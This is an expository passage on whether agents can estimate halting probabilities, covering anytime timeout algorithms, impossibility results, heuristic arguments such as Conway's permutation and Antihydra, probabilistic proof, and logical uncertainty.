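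Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*, turned this into an anytime algorithm, which gives an answer whenever it is stopped and a better one if allowed to run longer. The user picks a number $s$, and the algorithm calculates a timeout from $s$ and the program. If the program has not halted by then, the algorithm answers that it never will, with probability greater than $1 - 1/s$ "according to density".

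An agent needs a different kind of probability, the probability that the program will halt. The argument shows that the program either never halts or halts at one of a rare set of times. That doesn't make halting improbable, because every program that halts so late does so at one of those times. Only a thousand of the numbers up to a million are perfect squares, but a program that can stop only at square-numbered steps is no less likely to stop for that reason. Calude and Desfontaines point out that density is not a probability in the usual mathematical sense. One could infer that halting is improbable only by assuming that halting times are spread roughly evenly over the numbers, and the argument shows that they are not.

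The timeouts are also far too long for practical use. Calude and Stay give 3,484 bits as the length of a program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, so their timeout for it exceeds $10^{2097}$ steps. They call such computations hopeless for most interesting conjectures. Calude and Desfontaines showed that their own bound cannot be significantly improved.

Later versions take running times into account more directly. *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem* (Calude and Dumitrescu, 2018) gives the $x$-th program a weight of $2^{-x}$ divided by its running time if it halts, and zero if it does not. It scales the weights to add up to one and sets the timeout so that the halting programs that outlast it have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$. Before scaling, all the programs after the thirtieth have a combined weight of less than a billionth, so an algorithm could be wrong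 about nearly every halting program on the list and still have a tiny error by this measure.

$\varepsilon$ limits the probability that the algorithm gives the wrong answer about a program that halts. It corresponds to $S$ in the formula above, with programs weighted unequally. To judge how likely a program that is still running is to halt, an agent also needs $p$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and 99.9% of programs halt, counted with the same weights, the answer "never halts" is wrong about half the time.

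In a follow-up, Calude and Dumitrescu, in *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem*, acknowledge that the choice of distribution can be "rather subjective and hard to substantiate". They propose to estimate it by sampling:

1. Choose an acceptable error $\varepsilon$, a smaller margin $\lambda$, and a probability $\delta$ of drawing a misleading sample.
2. Sample at least $\frac{1}{2\lambda^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ halting programs independently and record their running times.
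3. Sort the times, and take as the timeout the one below which a share of about $1 - \varepsilon + \lambda$ of the sample lies.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\lambda = 0.005$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this takes 92,104 programs, and the timeout is the 91,644th shortest running time. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of the halting programs in the population will run longer than this timeout.

The statistics are sound, and the timeout may be quite short. The second step is difficult because a fair sample of all halting programs needs to include the ones that take longest, and we only learn that a program halts when we see it halt or prove that it will. If a researcher draws programs at random and discards those still running after a billion steps, the estimated $S$ describes only programs that halt within a billion steps. It leaves out the programs that halt later, which the timeout is supposed to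 guard against.

### Programs that outlast any timeout

No better sampling method can make the error vanish for arbitrarily long programs. We can see this with Calude and Stay's example of a universal machine, which can run every other machine's programs. We list all Turing machines as $M_1, M_2, M_3$ and so on. When the universal machine $U$ reads a program made of $i$ zeros, a one and a text $x$, it runs $M_i$ on $x$. Let $T(n)$ be any computable timeout for programs of $n$ bits. We can assume that $T(n)$ never decreases as $n$ grows and that $U$ takes at least one step for every step it simulates.

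1. Build a machine that, given a text $x$ of $m$ bits, calculates $T(2m)$, counts past that number and halts.
2. This machine is somewhere on the list, say as $M_j$.
3. The program made of $j$ zeros, a one and $x$ has $n = m + j + 1$ bits. If $m$ is greater than $j$, then $n$ is at most $2m$, so the program is still running at time $T(n)$. It halts later.
4. Only the first $j + 1$ bits of this program are fixed. Programs of this form therefore make up a share $2^{-(j+1)}$ of all $n$-bit programs, for every sufficiently large $n$.

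The answer "never halts" is wrong for every program in this family, and the family's share of programs does not shrink as programs get longer. Correcting the checker for this family or giving it a longer timeout does not help, for the same reason as in the halting proof.

The fixed share can be extremely small. Even with a more economical coding of machines, where a 50-bit description takes up 102 bits of the program, programs built on one such machine would make up about one in $5 \times 10^{30}$. Someone drawing programs at random would almost certainly never draw one. The construction refutes the claim that a computable timeout can make the error as small as we like for all long programs, but this family alone does not show that the error is large enough to notice.

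Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2016), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, proved a more general result about every algorithm that tries to answer halting questions, with or without a timeout. They consider optimal programming languages, in which the shortest program for any result is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. For every algorithm, the share of programs of up to $n$ bits on which it gives a wrong answer or none stays above some positive number for all large $n$.

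The proof uses the number $H_n$ of programs of up to $n$ bits that halt. Anyone who knows $H_n$ can run all these programs until that many have halted, and then knows that the rest never will. They can then list the outputs and pick a text that isn't among them, which no program of up to $n$ bits produces. If $H_n$ had a description much shorter than $n$ bits, that description and this procedure would together form a program of fewer than $n$ bits that produces the text, which is a contradiction. So $H_n$ cannot be compressed by more than a fixed number of bits.

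An algorithm that failed on very few programs could be used to compress $H_n$, the number of $n$-bit programs that halt. If it fails on only $2^{-d}$ of the $n$-bit programs, counting its "halts" answers gives $H_n$ to within roughly $2^{n-d}$, and about $n - d$ more bits are enough to correct the count. This saves about $d$ bits, apart from the few needed to state $d$. Since $H_n$ can be compressed by at most a fixed number of bits, however large $n$ is, $d$ cannot grow without limit.

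Each algorithm has its own lower limit in this theorem, so the theorem alone does not rule out better and better algorithms. But Bienvenu and colleagues also show that, for each optimal language, every algorithm exceeds a single positive error rate at infinitely many program lengths. Both results also hold for algorithms that toss coins. However, for any error rate above zero, some algorithm stays below it at infinitely many lengths. That algorithm uses a built-in number just below the highest share of halting programs that keeps recurring as $n$ grows. It runs the programs until the share that has halted reaches this number, then outputs "never halts" for the rest. Although a suitable number exists for every error rate, no program can find one for each.

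These results bear on both unknowns in the timeout formula, $p$ and $S$. If we draw programs uniformly, $p$ is the share that halt, and Bienvenu and colleagues prove that this share does not converge as programs get longer. Every computable sequence of estimates eventually stays wrong by at least some fixed amount. They also show that if at most about $2^{-k}$ of the programs are to be still running at the timeout but halt later, the timeout must be roughly as long as the running time of the longest-running halting program of $k$ bits. Each halving of that share therefore moves the necessary timeout up by about one place in a busy beaver sequence. In a particular language, a short timeout may be enough for modest reliability, but no formula gives the timeout for every level of reliability.

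Calude and Stay's theorem is consistent with these negative results because Calude and Stay assume a distribution over running times. If the running times of uniformly drawn programs followed a distribution that we could compute for each length, we could use it to calculate timeouts with a vanishing error. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that no such timeouts can be calculated for an optimal language, so the assumption is false for programs drawn uniformly from one, though it may still be true for a narrower set of programs.

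### Machines that fall off their tape

Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that an algorithm can decide halting for almost all Turing machines whose tape has a left-hand end. Its answers are never wrong, and the share of $n$-state machines for which it gives an answer tends to 100% as $n$ grows.

The method runs a machine until it halts, falls off the end of the tape or returns to an earlier state. In the first two cases the answer is known, and in the third the method gives no answer. It works because a randomly chosen machine behaves at first like a random walk. Each time the machine enters a new state, it follows an instruction it has not used before, which is equally likely to move it left or right. The machine starts on the leftmost cell, so about half of all machines fall off at the first step, another eighth at the third and a sixteenth at the fifth. A random walk almost certainly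 crosses its starting point eventually, and a machine with more states usually walks for longer before it repeats one.

The convergence is slow. A rough calculation from the random walk suggests that the method gives no answer for about a quarter of machines with 100 states and just under 3% of those with a million. More importantly, most of the machines it gives an answer for crash almost immediately. An agent is likely to ask about machines that run long enough to do something useful, and these are concentrated among the ones the method leaves undecided.

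The argument also depends on the tape having an end. Bienvenu and colleagues note that it does not work for machines whose tape is endless in both directions, for which the corresponding question was still open in 2016. They also point out that most programs in a universal programming language could halt for trivial reasons. For example, a language could stop every program at once unless the second half of its text was all zeros. A timeout of one step would then be right about almost every program, but any useful program could still be written by adding zeros. Their requirement that the language be optimal excludes this language, because it doubles the length of programs.

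Calude and Stay give a similar warning about individual questions. One can design a universal machine on which a one-bit program tests the Riemann hypothesis, which would make the calculated threshold artificially small. One can also design a machine that takes an enormous number of steps to simulate each step of another. They conclude that the probability of halting must depend on the machine whose steps we count.

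Alexander Rybalov showed in 2007 that if a method for the halting problem is never wrong, the share of $n$-state Turing machines on which it abstains cannot shrink exponentially as $n$ grows. This holds for either kind of tape. Any machine with $k$ states can be padded to $n$ states by adding states that it never enters, with arbitrary instructions. The padded copy halts exactly if the original does. Each instruction has about $4n$ possibilities, and the original machine fixes $2k$ instructions, so its padded copies make up about $(4n)^{-2k}$ of all $n$-state machines. For a fixed $k$, this share falls as a power of $n$, which is slower than any exponential. A method that abstained on an exponentially small share would therefore have to answer at least one padded copy of every machine, and trying larger and larger copies would solve the halting problem.

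### Does this solve halting for agents?

Some enthusiasts have claimed that Calude's anytime algorithm effectively solves the halting problem for agents. They argue that an agent can run a program until the probability of error is acceptable, running it longer when more is at stake, and can assign a probability to "this program never halts" when its axioms cannot settle the question. Sceptics asked how many steps it takes to reach 99% confidence, and whether a compiler or a virus scanner could use the result. The enthusiasts replied that the algorithm gives well-defined odds that an agent could bet on.

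An agent with limited time does have to trade computation against certainty, and it can do so sensibly if it knows $p$ and $S$. But odds can be consistent with one another and still be badly calibrated. If an agent bets at 999 to 1 that programs still running at its timeout will never halt, an opponent who knows how it sets the timeout can offer it programs that count one step past the timeout and then halt. A virus author can similarly exploit a scanner that watches each program for a fixed time. In such cases, a value of $S$ measured on ordinary programs is no guide to the programs the agent will meet.

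The standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove every true claim that a program halts, so the agent needs help only with programs that never halt. The enthusiasts were therefore wrong to think the algorithm would also help with programs that halt but can't be proved to halt from the agent's axioms. A long run is evidence that a program never halts only to the extent that the agent's assumptions about running times are right.

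For some populations, an agent can measure $S$ without solving the halting problem. A planner can generate puzzles that it knows are solvable by starting from the goal and making random moves backwards. It can then run its search on each puzzle for $T$ steps. If it solves 99.9% of them, $S$ is about 0.001 for puzzles generated this way. That figure counts puzzles the search would have solved only with more than $T$ steps, because the planner already knew they had solutions. The planner still needs an estimate of how many of the puzzles it meets in practice are solvable, and some reason to think that the solvable ones are about as hard as those it generated.

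An agent sometimes doesn't need to settle whether any plan exists. Suppose a robot's battery allows only twenty moves, and its search has covered every plan of up to twenty moves without finding one that reaches the goal. The robot certainly cannot reach the goal on this charge, whether or not a longer plan exists.

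## Strong evidence for statements without proof

When we use a timeout, we judge a program by how long other programs usually run. For some, we can do better by looking at how the program itself works. Mathematicians do this with heuristic arguments, estimating what a fixed mathematical process will do by treating it as if it were random. Some of these estimates favor one answer so strongly that hardly anyone doubts it, although nobody can prove it.

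### Conway's permutation

The mathematician John Conway proposed the word "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious", for conclusions of this kind. His main example, as Conway (2013), in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, presents it, is a rule that turns each positive whole number into another:

- an even number $2k$ becomes $3k$;
- a number of the form $4k+1$ becomes $3k+1$;
- a number of the form $4k-1$ becomes $3k-1$.

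Starting from 8, the rule gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34, 51, 38, 57, 43, 32, 48, 72 and so on. It also works backwards, because every number comes from exactly one number. Going back from 8 gives 11, 15, 10, 13, 17, 23, 31 and 41. Some numbers return to where they started, as 4 does after 6, 9, 7 and 5. If 8 did the same, its forward and backward sequences would eventually meet, but Conway believes they never do.

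The rule multiplies an even number by 3/2 and an odd number by about 3/4. If large numbers in the sequence are even half the time, two steps multiply by 9/8 on average, so one step multiplies by $\sqrt{9/8}$, or about 1.061. Twelve steps multiply by

$$\left(\tfrac{9}{8}\right)^{6} = \frac{531{,}441}{262{,}144} \approx 2.027 .$$

Going backwards, the numbers grow by a factor of about 1.973 in twelve steps. Conway followed the sequence in both directions until the numbers exceeded $10^{400}$, and a later graph shows it passing $10^{5000}$ after 200,000 steps. The average growth factor predicts about $10^{5100}$.

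Conway admits to one anomaly, in the sequence that starts from 82. It reaches about $5.5 \times 10^{63}$ after 1,981 steps, then falls to about $7.3 \times 10^{58}$ over the next 227, a drop by a factor of more than 75,989. He expected it to rise over those 227 steps by a factor of nearly $2^{19}$, or about 500,000. He concedes that this casts some doubt on the probabilistic arguments.

In the random model, each forward step multiplies the reciprocal of the current number by 2/3 or 4/3 with equal probability, so on average the reciprocal stays the same. A positive quantity with this property has at most one chance in $F$ of ever growing $F$-fold. The chance that a sequence ever falls by a factor of 75,989 from a given point is therefore at most one in 75,989, and the same bound holds going backwards. But Conway's graph follows six sequences for 20,000 steps each way, which gives 240,000 points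 where a fall could begin. Neighbouring points share the same fall, so the chance of seeing one somewhere in the graph is perhaps 5 or 10%. The fall is a little unlikely under the model, but it doesn't refute it. By the same bound, a sequence that has reached $10^{5000}$ has less than one chance in $10^{4999}$ of ever falling back to 8.

### Why Conway expects no proof

If the cycle of 8 were finite, anyone could in principle prove this by listing its members. If the cycle is infinite, no sound axioms can refute that fact. Conway thinks the usual axioms can't prove it either, which would make it independent of them.

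Conway has a theorem about a more complicated rule of the same type, with 24 cases instead of three. Such rules can imitate any computer program. For any consistent axioms we choose, there is a starting number from which this rule never reaches 1, but the axioms can't prove that it never does. The theorem doesn't apply to the simpler rule. For that rule, Conway argues that nothing forces the cycle containing 8 to be infinite. There is always a tiny chance that its two ends will meet at some enormous number, and he sees no reason for the axioms to rule this out. He adds that it is probably also impossible to prove that no proof exists.

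Conway's case that no proof exists is much weaker than his case that the cycle is infinite. A heuristic argument also leaves a small chance that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, but Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s using structure that the heuristic argument ignores. Conway has to assume that his permutation has no such structure, and the only evidence for this is that nobody has found any.

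Conway replies to readers who still want a proof that the proportion of published proofs containing fallacies is far greater than the tiny chance that he is wrong. This comparison is unfair to proofs because their error rate covers every way they go wrong, while Conway's tiny chance assumes that the random model is right. A fair comparison would use the error rate of random models, which is far higher than one in $10^{400}$.

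### Antihydra

Antihydra, one of the six-state machines whose halting is still undecided, allows a similar argument. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* proves that, after a few opening steps, the machine in effect keeps track of a height $b$, which starts at 0, and a number $n$, which starts at 4. It then repeats the following:

1. If $n$ is even, add 2 to $b$.
2. If $n$ is odd, subtract 1 from $b$, or halt if $b$ is already 0.
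3. Replace $n$ by $3n/2 + 2$, rounded down.

The number $n$ runs through 4, 8, 14, 23, 36, 56 and 86, while $b$ runs through 0, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7 and 9. The machine halts if odd values of $n$ ever outnumber even values by more than two to one.

Suppose that each $n$ is even or odd with equal probability, independently of the others. Then $b$ follows a random walk with steps of +2 and −1. Let $x$ be the chance that the walk ever gets one level below its present height. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it goes up two levels and has to come down three, one at a time, with chance $x^3$. So

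$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x^3, \qquad\text{or}\qquad (x-1)(x^2+x-1)=0 .$$

The only positive solutions are 1 and $(\sqrt5-1)/2 \approx 0.618$. Because the walk rises by half a level per step on average, it isn't certain to fall, so $x$ is the smaller one. To halt from height $b$, the walk has to fall $b+1$ levels, and the chance of this is

$$P(b) = \left(\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\right)^{b+1} .$$

At the start, the formula gives a 62% chance of halting. After six steps, when the height is 9, the chance is 0.8%. Researchers have simulated $2^{38}$ (about 275 billion) repetitions of the rule, which brought the height above $2^{37}$. At that height, the chance that Antihydra ever halts is less than one in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

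Proving this would require knowing something about which numbers in the sequence are odd. The numbers grow like powers of 3/2, and a long-standing problem of Kurt Mahler's about the fractional parts of such powers is closely related. A proof would only have to show that the odd numbers never get too far ahead, not that the sequence behaves randomly, but nobody can prove even that. Brubaker reports in *Why busy beaver hunters fear the Antihydra* that researchers don't expect to determine the sixth busy beaver value soon, because they would first have to understand this machine.

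Heuristic arguments can also predict that a machine will halt. BusyBeaverWiki's *Probvious* describes a machine called Lucy's Moonlight whose behaviour resembles a series of independent trials, each with the same chance of halting. If the resemblance holds, the machine will almost certainly halt eventually. An agent that relied on a timeout would instead conclude that the machine never halts, and would become more confident the longer it watched.

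### Presuming independence

Both arguments depend on treating successive numbers as unrelated. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the general principle that if we have estimated the probabilities of two events but know nothing about how they are related, we should provisionally treat them as independent and multiply the probabilities.

Their main example is twin primes. A random number $n$ up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, and so is $n+2$. If these events are independent, both numbers are prime with probability about $1/\ln^2 N$, so there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs up to $N$. This count grows without limit as $N$ increases, and applying the principle again gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs.

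The same calculation for $x$ and $x+1$ also gives infinitely many prime pairs with probability 1. But one of two consecutive numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty due to chance, which the calculated probability measures, from what they call defeasibility, the possibility that someone will notice a connection that changes the whole calculation. The figures for Conway's cycle and for Antihydra measure only chance, so an agent shouldn't bet at anything like those odds.

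Fermat's Last Theorem shows how large a revision can be. It states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. For a given $a$, there are $a^n$ numbers between $a^n$ and $2a^n$. Exactly $a$ of them have the form $a^n + b^n$ with $b$ no larger than $a$, and about $(\sqrt[n]{2}-1)a$ are $n$-th powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of matches is about

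$$\frac{a \cdot (\sqrt[n]{2}-1)\,a}{a^n} = \frac{\sqrt[n]{2}-1}{a^{\,n-2}} .$$

Summed over all $a$, this is infinite for $n = 2$ and $n = 3$ and finite for larger $n$. Christiano and colleagues obtain these first estimates:

| Exponent | Estimated chance of a solution | Actual solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | infinitely many |
| 3 | 100% | none |
| 4 | 2.8% | none |
| 5 | 0.14% | none |
| 6 and above, together | 0.005% | none |

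For cubes, the argument predicts about one solution with numbers up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. The chance of finding none up to a million is about 5%, which is low enough to be suspicious but not to settle the question. The explanation is that a fixed formula generates larger solutions from any solution in cubes, and every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Solutions for different values of $a$ are therefore far from independent, and once we know that having no small solutions means having none at all, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.

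In another case the heuristic argument was right and a great mathematician was wrong. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that no fourth power is the sum of three others. The same kind of calculation predicts infinitely many exceptions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and the smallest is

$$95800^4 + 217519^4 + 414560^4 = 422481^4 .$$

A search that stopped at 400,000 would have supported Euler.

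Nobody has yet turned this style of reasoning into a precise method. Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a statement and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a probability, much as a proof checker takes a statement and a proof and reports whether the proof is valid. They list six properties the program should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They know of no program that has all six. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies such requirements for logical circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates of some kind were usually too high, it should already have lowered them.

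Even an ideal estimator's estimates would sometimes become less accurate with more information. Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each +1 or −1 and nothing more is known, so the best estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that $A$ is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid proof has moved the estimate further from it.

### Why mathematicians trust such arguments

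Goldbach's conjecture holds for every even number up to $4 \times 10^{18}$, but this alone is not persuasive. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, finds stronger evidence in counts of the ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes. A model that treats the primes as random, apart from simple facts about small divisors, predicts these counts closely. For example, it predicts that multiples of 3 have about twice as many such sums as other even numbers. This evidence is stronger because the predictions could have failed in many more ways than the conjecture itself. The model also predicts the number of twin primes.

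Gowers argues that when we call a fixed statement "probably true", we are judging whether a certain kind of reason exists. He relies on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen only for a reason. If Goldbach's conjecture failed at some huge number $n$, then $n-p$ would not be prime for any prime $p$ below $n$. There would have to be a reason for that, and a reason of this kind would probably have had noticeable effects among the numbers already checked.

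This also explains why the same data don't support every claim that fits them. Gowers considers the statement that all even numbers above 2 are sums of two primes except the powers of $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. It agrees with every case anyone has checked, but nobody believes it. It could be false without any coincidence, since the pattern in the checked cases would only have to continue.

The no-coincidence principle itself has no proof. The case for it is its success so far, which Gowers calls mysterious and which is hard to measure. Christiano and colleagues sampled a list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they have no formal standard that would stop them from finding convincing arguments for false statements too.

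### When the numbers mislead

Gowers gives a striking example of misleading numerical evidence:

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

The number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ is not a whole number, but its first twelve decimal places are all 9s. Number theory explains why it is so close to a whole number. It is the sum of a series that starts with $640320^3$ and 744, and all the later terms are tiny.

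Tables of primes misled mathematicians for longer. The logarithmic integral $\mathrm{li}(x)$, which is the integral of $1/\ln t$ from 0 to $x$, estimates the number of primes up to $x$. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. It is too high in every table ever computed, and many people believed it always would be. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the number of primes overtakes the estimate infinitely often. The smallest known example is near $1.4 \times 10^{316}$.

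In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated, from plausible but unproved assumptions, that the count of primes exceeds its standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, for only about 0.000026% of numbers, measured on a logarithmic scale. The old belief that the count is always lower is therefore false, though it holds for almost every number. An agent that needs the answer for one number of ordinary size can safely rely on tables of prime counts, but a mathematical proof that assumes the belief holds for every number is invalid.

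The Mertens conjecture failed in a similar way. Each whole number is assigned the value 0 if a square larger than 1 divides it, and otherwise +1 or −1 according to whether it has an even or odd number of prime factors. $M(N)$ is the sum of these values up to $N$. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that $|M(N)|$ is less than $\sqrt N$ for every $N$ above 1. The bound holds for every such $N$ up to $10^{16}$. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985, but nobody has found a specific $N$ that violates it.

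A heuristic argument was more accurate here than the tables. In 1968 I. J. Good and R. F. Churchhouse compared the non-zero values with coin flips. A walk decided by coin flips eventually goes beyond any fixed multiple of $\sqrt N$, so they predicted that every conjecture of Mertens's type is false. A commenter on Scott Aaronson's blog post *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel* quotes their abstract.

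The coin-flip model was right about the conjecture but badly wrong about the size of $M(N)$. About 61% of the values that $M(N)$ adds up are non-zero. If their signs were coin flips, $|M(N)|$ would exceed $\sqrt N$ for about a fifth of all $N$, but it never does so for $N$ between 2 and $10^{16}$. The same reader quotes a note from 2000 in which Odlyzko calls the argument appealing but says it fails some important tests. An agent can therefore trust a random model more if it has also checked that the model's numerical predictions are correct. The random model of Antihydra passes a basic check of this kind, since Antihydra's height has risen at about the predicted rate.

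Antihydra also differs from both failed conjectures in how the risk of an exception adds up. The count of primes overtakes $\mathrm{li}(x)$ when an irregularity becomes a few times its usual size. Each larger range of numbers brings another chance of this, so it eventually happens, however small the chance is. Antihydra's chance of halting shrinks exponentially as its height grows, so its total chance of halting in the future is almost zero. A long run without an exception is strong evidence only when the risk shrinks this quickly, and we need a model to tell whether it does.

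### The limits of plausible argument

Some true statements have no proof. Aaronson shows that some also have no convincing heuristic explanation, if a computer can check the explanations and only true statements have them. Let $E$ be the checking program, and consider the sentence "This sentence has no convincing heuristic explanation accepted by $E$." If the sentence were false, $E$ would accept an explanation of a false statement, which the second condition rules out. The sentence is therefore true and has no explanation that $E$ accepts. Under these two conditions, a system of heuristic explanations is a proof system, so Gödel's theorem applies to it.

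A weaker requirement, which Aaronson credits to Christiano, would allow plausible arguments for false statements as well. The corresponding sentence states that it has no plausible argument. If the checker accepts an argument for it, that acceptance makes the sentence false. This is odd but not contradictory, because people often have plausible arguments for false statements. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that every true mathematical statement has a heuristic argument that makes it plausible.

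Whether this would help an agent depends on how many false statements the checker accepts. A checker that accepts everything satisfies the conjecture but is useless. Some error is unavoidable for claims that a program never halts, for the same reason that sound axioms can't prove all the true claims of this kind. Every checker fails on infinitely many programs, either by accepting an argument that a halting program runs forever or by accepting no argument for a program that does run forever.

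### Is proof special?

Mathematicians do not accept heuristic arguments as proofs, however convincing they are. They also generally refuse to count a run of the Miller–Rabin test as a proof that a number is prime, although enough rounds make it very unlikely that a composite number passes. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that this refusal has no epistemic basis, meaning none that concerns knowledge or truth rather than custom. Whatever virtue we claim for proofs, he argued, either some accepted proofs lack it or probabilistic ones have it too. Proofs don't bring certainty, because long ones often contain mistakes. They don't always bring understanding either, since some only work through an enormous list of cases.

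Kenny Easwaran replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that Fallis had overlooked a virtue of ordinary proofs, their transferability. An expert can become convinced by an ordinary proof just by going through its steps, without trusting the author. A probabilistic proof isn't transferable because its readers, though they can check every calculation, have to take the author's word that the numbers in it were chosen at random.

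For example, the composite number 221 passes a round of the Miller–Rabin test with 21, 47, 174 or 200, the only numbers below 221 that work apart from the trivial 1 and 220. An author could pick these four numbers and publish the rounds as evidence that 221 is prime, and readers who checked the arithmetic would find no mistakes. Readers can protect themselves by choosing new numbers and running the test again, but then they would be relying on their own experiment, and the published one would have added nothing.

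Easwaran's answer explains why a community of mathematicians should prefer proofs, but it doesn't show that an individual who has run the test honestly knows less than someone who has read a proof. Fallis seems to be right on that point, since an agent that draws its own random numbers doesn't have to trust an author.

Conway's heuristic argument and the one about Antihydra contain no secret random choices, so any reader can check the rules, the averages and the simulations. But checking each step can't rule out an overlooked connection. Selection is also a danger, as it was with 221. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for valid but misleading heuristic arguments will usually find some. If someone with an interest in the conclusion gives an agent such an argument, the agent therefore has to ask which other arguments that person left out, as it would not with a valid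 proof.

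## Degrees of belief in unproved statements

An agent can use a heuristic argument to assign a degree of belief to one statement. An agent that does this for many related statements needs rules for keeping its degrees of belief consistent and for revising them as it thinks. The usual form of probability theory, the obvious source of these rules, does not allow uncertainty about mathematics.

### Why probability demands certainty about theorems

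Two rules of probability make it hard to assign degrees of belief to unproved statements: logical truths have probability 1, and if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply these rules to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain about the digit. If the claim is false, they must be certain that it is false, so in neither case can they give it a probability of 10%. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. It extends to every computation that finishes, because the record of the run proves the output.

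The standard defence of the rules is a betting argument. An agent whose degrees of belief break them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that it considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives 60% to "221 is prime" will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if 221 is prime, and is certain to lose the money because 221 is 13 × 17. In 1990 the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that this defence is weak for mathematical beliefs because the bookmaker only has to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't, so the agent's loss is a sign of ignorance rather than irrationality.

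The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners. He later used the name "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought alone. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking required probability 1 only for statements a person knows, rather than for all logical truths. Someone may know A, and know that A implies B, without having inferred B. Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) considers an agent working with a finite set of sentences. The agent's probabilities have to respect only the logical connections it can establish within that set, and they may have to change when it adds a sentence.

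These proposals permit doubt about theorems, but they don't determine how much doubt is reasonable. Someone who was 90% confident for no reason that the 87,653rd digit was 7 could satisfy Hacking's rules until he calculated the digit.

### Probability does not escape uncomputability

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call an assignment of probabilities coherent if every theorem has probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements add up. They describe it as the state of knowledge that a reasoner might reach by thinking forever. A variant of the halting proof shows that no program can compute such an assignment, so a computable agent cannot meet the full demand even for arithmetic.

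A statement is refutable if the axioms prove its negation. Suppose that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and that a program P calculates a probability for every arithmetical statement, as precisely as we like. Suppose also that P gives 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable statement, and may give any probability to independent statements.

1. Turn P into a program S that always answers "yes" or "no". S calculates the probability to within 0.1 and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. It therefore answers "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable statement.
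2. Write a program q that constructs the sentence "q prints 'no'", runs S on it, prints the answer and stops.
3. If S answers "yes", q prints "yes". The record of the run then refutes the sentence, so S should have answered "no".
4. If S answers "no", q prints "no". The record then proves the sentence, so S should have answered "yes".

So P cannot exist. Logicians say that the theorems and the refutable statements are computably inseparable, meaning that no program that always answers can put all the theorems on one side and all the refutable statements on the other.

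Lowering the standard doesn't help much, because the same proof rules out any program that gives every theorem a probability of at least 70% and every refutable statement at most 30%. Every computable assignment therefore fails even this standard on some statement that a finite run would settle. That run, of the program q, takes little more time than calculating the probability the assignment gives to the sentence about q.

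### Learning from evidence

Bayesian agents revise their beliefs by conditioning, which means replacing the probability of a statement by its probability given the evidence. This step can turn computable probabilities into uncomputable ones, as Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved in 2011. Their construction goes roughly as follows:

1. Pick a program at random, choosing program number $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$. Toss a fair coin and record the result $C$ as 0 or 1.
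2. Write down an endless sequence $X$ of random binary digits, and run the chosen program alongside, one step for each digit. If the program halts, write $C$ as the next digit and then continue with random digits.

A computer can easily simulate this, since each digit of $X$ takes only finitely many steps. Suppose an agent sees the sequence $X$ and has to give the probability that the chosen program was number 5 and the coin gave 1. The sequence looks like fair coin tosses whichever program was chosen, so program 5 keeps its probability of 1/32. If program 5 halts, one digit of $X$ shows what $C$ must have been if that program was chosen, so the answer is 1/32 or 0. If program 5 never halts, $X$ gives no information about $C$ in the case where that program was chosen, so the answer is 1/64. An agent that could calculate such probabilities for every program could therefore solve the halting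 problem.

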